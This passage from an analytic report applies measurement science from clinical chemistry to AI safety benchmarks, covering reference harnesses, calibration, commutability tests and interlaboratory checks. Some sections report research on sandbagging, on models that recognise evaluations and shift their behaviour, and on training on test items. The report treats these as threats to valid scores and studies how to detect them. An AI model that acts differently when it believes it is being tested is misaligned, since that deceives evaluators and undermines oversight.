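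The testers repeat the comparison at each level of total score and combine the odds ratios, which is called the Mantel-Haenszel method. If the combined ratio is far from 1, reviewers examine the item. They may remove it or stop using it to link exams, unless the difference reflects something the exam is supposed to measure.

An AI evaluator could run the same check with two harnesses instead of two countries. Repeating items would be easier, because a model with fixed weights can take the same item in both harnesses without learning from the first attempt, whereas a student may remember the question. Finding enough test-takers would be harder. Exam boards have thousands of students, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had fewer than 200 models. They also used a single set of run settings, so their data can't show whether the items' difficulty changes in another configuration.

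The check also can't detect a change that affects every item equally. If a harness makes every item harder by the same amount, total scores fall too. The testers then match models run on that harness with weaker models run on the other one, and no single item looks unusual. The formula can't distinguish harder items from weaker models either, since raising every b by 1 has the same effect on P as lowering every θ by 1.

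Fonseca Rivera and colleagues produced such a case while studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. They told models through the system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, enough to move a model from refusing a typical harmful request half the time to refusing it about 84% of the time. A statistic that detects odd patterns of answers caught only about a fifth of these runs under two of the three wordings, though it caught at least 80% of runs in which the caution applied to only some items. The researchers caught most of the remaining runs by comparing each model with its own earlier ability. An evaluator who changes harness likewise needs results from models that took the test under both harnesses.

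The fitted difficulties can also depend on how the grader scores answers. On HarmBench, the formula fit the data slightly better when it allowed even very weak models some chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient grader could be the reason. With a stricter grader, those items would have different curves.

### Pooling scores from different harnesses

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores obtained under different configurations. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup and collected others from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same scaffold for every model.

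In the example with models X, Y and Z, suppose Z scored 12% on the hard benchmark only because the harness failed to recognize many correct answers, and that Z should have scored 27%. The benchmark's difficulty is then 2 instead of 3, and Y's capability is also 2, the same as X's. An error in someone else's test of Z had raised Y's estimated capability by one unit, or almost two years of progress at the frontier.

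The MMLU scores from 2023 give an idea of the size of real effects. On this scale, with a slope of 1, moving from the Berkeley code to EleutherAI's harness lowers LLaMA 65B by 0.61, lowers Falcon 40B by 0.13 and raises Falcon 7B by 0.46. Treating the two harnesses as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, would account for one harness being harder than the other. It can't account for LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B changing places, because the formula gives the more capable model the higher score on every benchmark. Among the small models that Li and colleagues tested, flip rates of up to 48% suggest that such reversals are also common on safety benchmarks.

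Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be useful, and they have good evidence that it is. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explain an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores. Estimated capability also predicts a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, better than most single benchmarks do (R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62).

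Defenders can add that harness errors partly average out. A model in the data has about seven scores, so an error of 0.61 in one would move its estimated capability by about 0.08. The misfits are also visible and sometimes informative. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, and Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. Comparing raw percentages from different harnesses also requires a stronger assumption, that the harness has no effect.

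These replies are convincing for long trends in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, and a few bad scores won't hide that gap. They are weaker for close comparisons, because the ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 of one another. Averaging also doesn't help if a company's setups favor its own models on every benchmark. For safety, a single factor left more than half of the variance unexplained, so laboratories would need a separate scale for each trait, with enough shared models on each.

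## Applying the clinical chain to one safety benchmark

To make scores on a refusal benchmark comparable, an evaluator could try the steps that worked for hemoglobin A1c. The example below uses an imaginary benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests, scored by the percentage that the model refuses.

A search found no published proposal to test AI evaluations for commutability, so the mapping from clinical chemistry to AI is this report's own. The search did not cover the medical database PubMed.

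### Earlier calls for a science of AI measurement

Researchers have wanted to apply metrology, the science of measurement, to AI evaluation since at least 2019. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argued that a benchmark is an instrument, so anyone who publishes a score should also report the instrument's precision. Its example was WS353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers used WS353 to compare AI systems without checking whether it was precise enough to detect the differences between them. Welty and colleagues added that, under the rules of metrology, changing the raters' guidelines creates a new instrument. By that standard, the twelve wordings of a grader's instructions tried on DeepSeek V3 count as separate instruments.

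Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, called for a separate profession of "model metrology", much as microscope making became its own specialty. They preferred narrow, constantly changing tests. One of their examples is Air Canada, which a court held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. General benchmarks had not revealed this risk. A metrologist could have had another model play confused, angry or dishonest customers and checked every chatbot reply against the written policy. But tests that keep changing are hard to combine with a fixed reference procedure.

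Five researchers from Britain's National Physical Laboratory helped write *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper credits metrology with good methods for estimating uncertainty, but argues that tests of single replies miss the long-term effects of people using AI. The laboratory now has money to work on such questions. The official contract notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax for the four years from April 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the measurement science behind AI testing as one of the centre's three areas of work.

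### A chain for refusals

| Step | Hemoglobin A1c | Refusal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | hemoglobin with glucose attached at one defined place | refusals under stated conditions |
| Reference procedure | enzyme and mass spectrometry | one fully specified harness with human graders |
| Reference material | pooled patient blood | open models with assigned scores |
| Calibration | manufacturer sets its calibrator's value | laboratory corrects its routine harness's scores |
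| Result | patient's value with its uncertainty | new model's score with its uncertainty |

The measurand needs a precise definition, such as the percentage of these 1,000 requests that a model refuses in its first reply, averaged over repeated runs. The model receives each request in English, with no system prompt, no tools and its developer's default settings. A reply counts as a refusal if at least two of three trained people classify it as one using a written rubric.

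Each part of this definition removes a source of disagreement. "First reply" rules out counting the worst of 100 attempts. "These 1,000 requests" limits the score to the benchmark's own items. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) points out that evaluators usually also care about similar tasks, but in practice they just average the results on the test items.

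A laboratory that adds a system prompt would get a different refusal rate without making a mistake, because the rate, like an enzyme's activity, depends on the procedure that defines it. The reference procedure therefore belongs at the top of the chain.

The reference procedure has to fix everything the definition leaves open, including the chat template, the serving software, the numerical precision and a token limit high enough that no reply reaches it. The international network's best practice document, NAAIMES (2026), is a useful outline because it covers the work from designing the protocol through writing the code to debugging. The procedure would also make the choices that the document leaves to each evaluator.

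Human grading makes the procedure slow. Three people grading 1,000 replies make 3,000 judgments, which take 50 hours at one minute each. A developer couldn't do that every week, but a few laboratories could do it occasionally to assign scores to reference models.

The graders' marks also need an uncertainty estimate. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard guides to measurement uncertainty cover only quantities, whereas "refusal" is a category. It proposes giving each possible category a probability. Suppose that 900 replies are clear, and each of the other 100 has a 70% chance of being labelled a refusal. The expected number of refusals among those 100 is 70, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 4.6, which is less than half a percentage point of the total score.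 But if another panel reads the rubric differently and labels none of the 100 as refusals, the score drops by 7 points, so a clearer rubric would help more than extra graders.

### Reference models that laboratories can copy exactly

Reference models have one great advantage over donated blood, which is that anyone can copy them exactly. A pool of blood runs out, and its replacement is never quite the same. A laboratory can prove that its copy of a model's weights is exact by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one bit of the file does. Hundreds of laboratories could therefore measure the same sample for decades without using it up.

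This works only for models with downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem for outside hosts of open models, whose customers can't tell whether they are getting the original or a modified substitute. Laboratories should therefore run reference models from their own verified copies.

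For scores to be comparable, identical weights also have to run at the same numerical precision. When Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three models, most scores barely changed. But in one configuration of XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, Yi scored 70.5% at 4 bits and 49.8% at 16 bits. The other two models' scores changed by no more than 5 points in that configuration.

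A laboratory would publish these details with its results. Li and colleagues suggest a "GRID card" that records each setting, the hash of the weights, the score, how much the score changes in other configurations, and which factors were not varied. They warn that a developer can still make a score look stable by choosing which configurations to include.

### A worked example of calibration

Suppose that a laboratory's routine harness uses a cheap model grader. The laboratory wants to convert its scores to the reference harness's scale. In this invented example, models A to D are ordinary models, and R and S are two candidate reference models, each with an assigned score of 75:

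| Model | Reference harness | Routine harness | Difference | Corrected with R (add 6) | Corrected with S (subtract 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 | −6 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 70 | 65 | −5 | 71 | 63 |
| C | 80 | 73 | −7 | 79 | 71 |
| D | 90 | 85 | −5 | 91 | 83 |
| R | 75 | 69 | −6 | 75 | |
| S | 75 | 77 | +2 | | 75 |

The routine harness scores the ordinary models 5.75 points too low on average. A laboratory that calibrates with R measures 69 instead of 75, so it adds 6 to every score. This brings all four ordinary models within 1 point of their reference scores. A laboratory that calibrates with S measures 77 instead of 75, so it subtracts 2 from every score, which worsens the average error from −5.75 to −7.75 points.

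S might behave differently because of how it writes. For example, the routine grader might detect refusals by looking for apologies. It would then miss some refusals from A to D and R, which often refuse by changing the subject. If S apologizes before nearly every reply, even when it goes on to help, the grader would count some of its harmful replies as refusals. The laboratory couldn't discover this from S alone, because S gets exactly its assigned score after the correction.

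The commutability test would reveal the problem. It subtracts the ordinary models' average difference from the reference model's difference:

R: −6 − (−5.75) = −0.25

S: +2 − (−5.75) = +7.75

The uncertainty comes from the formula for blood samples. Suppose that the laboratory runs each reference model five times on both harnesses, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The ordinary models' differences have a standard deviation of 0.96. The expanded uncertainty is then

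U = 1.9 × √((1² + 1²)/5 + 0.96²/4) ≈ 1.5 points

If the laboratory had decided beforehand to tolerate 2 points, R would pass, since its interval runs from about −1.8 to 1.3. S would clearly fail. A real study would need many more than four ordinary models, because the clinical procedure requires at least 30 patient samples and its factor of 1.9 isn't meant for such small numbers. The models should also come from different developers, because thirty slightly retrained versions of one model would give the laboratory little more information than the original.

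### When no reference model can help

Replacing S with R fixes the problem above. It wouldn't help if the two harnesses disagreed by very different amounts from model to model. Suppose that the ordinary models' differences were +4, −14, +1 and −14, which also average −5.75. R would again be close to the average, and the laboratory would again add 6:

| Model | Reference harness | Routine harness | After adding 6 | Error |
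|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 70 | +10 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 62 | −8 |
| C | 80 | 81 | 87 | +7 |
| D | 90 | 76 | 82 | −8 |

The average error after correction is +0.25, as before, but every model's score is off by at least 7 points. A now ranks above B, and C above D. Adding a different number can't restore the order, and neither can any formula that always turns a higher routine score into a higher corrected score.

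Calibration can remove a bias that is the same for every model, but not a large model-by-harness interaction. In chemists' terms, the harnesses differ in selectivity because they respond to different features of the model's replies.

Correcting a bias that changes steadily along the scale requires at least two reference models. The grader from the jailbreak section caught 75.3% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the rest. With that grader, reference models that truly comply with 10% and 50% of requests would appear to comply with 18.1% and 43.5%. A straight line through those two points converts a new model's measured 30.8% to its true rate of 30%. A laboratory with only the 10% model would subtract 8.1 points and report 22.7%. The line works only if the grader makes the same kinds of errors on every model.

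The interaction also belongs in the stated uncertainty. Suppose that a laboratory calibrates with four reference models like R and tests model C. It might have a standard uncertainty of 1.0 point from the assigned scores, 0.8 from the routine run, and 1.0 because C may respond to the harness a little differently from the average model. The four reference models have such quirks too, which contribute 1.0/√4, or 0.5. The total is

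√(1.0² + 0.8² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.7 points

With this doubled, model C's score is 79 ± 3.4, so a regulator with a threshold of 80 couldn't tell whether C had reached it. In the second version of the example, the interaction contributes 9.6 points of uncertainty from C and 4.8 from the reference models. C's score would then be 87 ± 22, a range too wide to be useful.

### How large real interactions are

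The 2023 MMLU scores described earlier, for eight models in three harnesses, include both situations. HELM's scores are on average 0.3 points higher than the Berkeley code's, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 1.1, so those two harnesses are easy to link. EleutherAI's scores are on average 2.1 points lower than the Berkeley code's, but the differences have a standard deviation of 9.5, about the same as in the hopeless example above.

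Some of that variation is systematic, but even the best-fitting straight line for predicting the Berkeley scores has a typical error of 7.5 points. Its prediction is almost 10 points too high for Falcon 40B and 5 points too low for LLaMA 65B.

Calibration therefore works well between harnesses that need little adjustment, but it fails when harnesses measure different things. AI laboratories should first agree on what they are measuring, as the chemists who standardized hemoglobin A1c did. For this benchmark, that means agreeing on how to read an answer.

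MMLU isn't a safety test, and the evidence for refusals is thinner. In Li and colleagues' experiments with text scoring on XSTest, differences between the three models accounted for 9% of the variation in scores. The average effects of the prompt, the worked examples and the sampling method accounted for 22%, and interactions for 54%. Some of those interactions are between two settings, such as the prompt and the number of examples, and could affect every model alike, so 54% is an upper limit on the share that calibration can't remove. That share is very uncertain because the experiments covered only three small models.

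In the same data, Yi is a real counterpart to reference model S. An evaluator who used Yi to convert 4-bit XSTest scores to 16-bit scores, in the configuration described above, would subtract 20.7 points from models that needed a correction of at most 5 points.

Interactions may be smaller for today's models, because XSTest scores varied much less in the larger Qwen and Yi models. But graders can cause interactions too, as they did with Claude 2.1. Someone would have to run about 30 current models through two refusal harnesses to find out how common such interactions are.

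### The dispute over what safety means

Many researchers, including Yu and colleagues, doubt that existing benchmarks measure safety well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps that undermine their validity. These gaps matter because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains, a score describes a model's results on particular items, but people who use it to certify a system treat it as a measure of a hidden property.

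Laboratories could use the chain to standardize how they measure refusals of the 1,000 requests without settling this dispute or defining safety, just as chemists standardized hemoglobin A1c without agreeing on a definition of health. They would have to give the score a similarly narrow name, one that refers to refusals rather than safety. They should also publish a second score for harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get 100% on this benchmark.

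The objection still has force, because no study has linked refusal rates to harm the way the diabetes trial linked hemoglobin A1c to complications. A developer could report a refusal rate of 79 ± 3.4, with a complete traceability chain, and nobody would know how much harm a drop to 70 would cause. People might even trust the number too much because it looks precise.

### Models that recognize the test

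Unlike a blood sample, a model may detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Transcripts don't always reveal this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

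Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. Anthropic gave 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 a score indicating that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. For three other recent Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

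The effect on the chain depends on where the model recognizes the test. Suppose a model refuses 10 points more often when it recognizes a test. If it does so equally on both harnesses, both scores rise by 10 points and laboratories still agree, but the scores overstate how often the model refuses real users. If it recognizes the test only on the reference harness, the difference between the harnesses changes by 10 points for this model.

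That would be another model-by-harness interaction, because models differ in how often they show unprompted awareness of being evaluated, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. An old open model that rarely shows this awareness could be a poor reference for a new one that nearly always does, much as processed blood can be a poor reference for fresh blood.

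Test recognition is a serious threat to valid scores, and the clinical chain has no remedy for it. Laboratories can measure part of the problem by placing some of the requests in realistic conversations and comparing the refusal rates, and they could publish the gap next to the main score. But a model that also recognizes the realistic version as a test would show no gap.

### Models trained on the test

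Developers may also train on the requests, deliberately or because the requests have leaked onto the web. Saxon and colleagues report that models overfit even to hidden test sets if the sets never change, which is one reason they prefer tests that generate new items.

Reference models make it easier to change the requests. A model whose weights were frozen before anyone wrote the requests can't have trained on them. When a laboratory introduces a new set of 1,000 requests, it can run the old reference models on both sets to see whether the new set is harder. Suppose they average 75 on each, but a new model scores 92 on the old set and 81 on the new one. The 11-point gap suggests that its developer trained it on the old requests or very similar ones, though the new model may instead respond differently to some topics.

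This would let the requests change while the rest of the procedure stayed fixed. It wouldn't fully satisfy Saxon and colleagues, who want tests designed for each use. A customer service chatbot and a coding agent would need separate chains, and most individual uses are too small to justify one.

### Models and tests that expire

The hemoglobin A1c effort took about 20 years, but AI developers release important new models every few months. Even if the weights of old models are preserved, new models become less similar to them. A reference model that can't reason before answering may be useless for calibrating a harness that tests reasoning models.

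*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a deeper version of this objection. Methods that compare a subject with a population need a fairly stable population, and AI models don't form one, because frontier models keep changing and developers build only a few models at each scale. The paper recommends comparing systems with a fixed standard instead. Assigned scores on a reference procedure would provide such a standard, but the commutability test still needs a sample of ordinary models. That sample may become outdated, because next year's models may write quite different replies, whereas patients' blood changes little from year to year. A commutability verdict should therefore have an expiry date, and laboratories would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models.

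They could do so fairly quickly. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 375 open models on 30 benchmarks, so finding 30 models would not be difficult. Those models have at most 32 billion parameters, though, and a study should include larger ones. For 30 models and 1,000 requests, the three human graders would make 90,000 judgments. At one minute each, that is 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

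Most of the 20 years went into steps that computers don't speed up much, such as reaching agreement and getting manufacturers to adopt what was agreed. The thyroid hormone tests show that these steps can fail even when the science works. Building a chain for one benchmark and a handful of harnesses might take months, but an effort to cover every safety benchmark would probably always lag behind new models.

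### A fixed procedure that understates the danger

A benchmark of plain requests in English provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could obtain. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games showed how far results from a fixed procedure can fall short of best effort. If a regulator relied on a traceable refusal rate to decide whether a model was safe to release, attackers would soon find prompts that the procedure left out.

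Laboratories therefore need a separate measurand for what skilled people can get out of a model. The procedure could fix the effort instead of the prompts, for example by giving a team 40 hours and a set amount of computing power. Scores would vary more, because teams differ in skill.

Reference models could help here too, by testing the team's skill. Suppose earlier teams got a reference model to comply with 80% of harmful requests, and a new team with the same budget manages only 30%. If the new team then reports 5% for a new model, a regulator would have reason to doubt the result, because the low figure may well reflect the team's lack of skill.

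### Which parts are worth adopting

The reference procedure looks clearly worthwhile even if nobody builds the rest of the chain, because it would define "refusal rate" and laboratories that depart from the procedure could state exactly how. Human grading is its weakest part. Two clinicians agreed only moderately about which medical answers were appropriate, and refusal graders may do no better until they have a very good rubric.

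Calibration is the least promising step. A hospital has to correct its analyzer's results because it can't change the chemistry inside, but an AI laboratory can usually change its software. When Singapore's first GSM8K score came out too low, the institutes aligned the software instead of adding a correction to every future score. Aligning the software also removed any interaction that the bug caused. Calibration makes more sense when a laboratory can't use the reference procedure directly, for example because it needs an inexpensive grader for weekly tests or wants to convert old scores for models that are no longer available.

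The commutability test is useful mainly because it shows when to give up on calibration. It should be run before anyone publishes a conversion between two harnesses. If the difference between the harnesses varies little from model to model, a simple correction would be safe; otherwise, the laboratories would need to find out what their harnesses do differently. The test can't predict how an unusual new model will behave, so a passing result is less trustworthy here than in medicine.

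The interlaboratory check has the strongest case for starting now, because the organizer needs only the weights, the requests and a deadline, and could begin before anyone finishes a reference procedure. VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* explains that organizers of such checks compare the results anonymously, which might make AI developers more willing to take part. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) notes that ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires every laboratory to join these checks or other interlaboratory comparisons.

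The network's multilingual exercise is the closest existing work on refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the quality of models' refusals and the performance of the graders. It also includes annotation guidelines and examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, which could be a starting point for the rubric.

Once a reference score exists, the organizer can also check whether each laboratory's stated uncertainty is realistic. A common measure divides the laboratory's error by the combined expanded uncertainties:

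E = (laboratory's score − reference score) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

A value of E between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose the reference score is 75 ± 2 and a laboratory reports 71 ± 3. Then E is −4/√13, or about −1.1, so the laboratory has either made an error or claimed too much precision.

The organizer would have to keep the reference score secret until everyone had submitted. With a well-known open model, laboratories could look up the assigned score and adjust their setup until their result matched it. One solution is to retrain an open model slightly, so that its refusal rate changes by an unknown amount, and send the new weights to every laboratory. Chemists do something similar when they add a known amount of a substance to a sample before sending it out.
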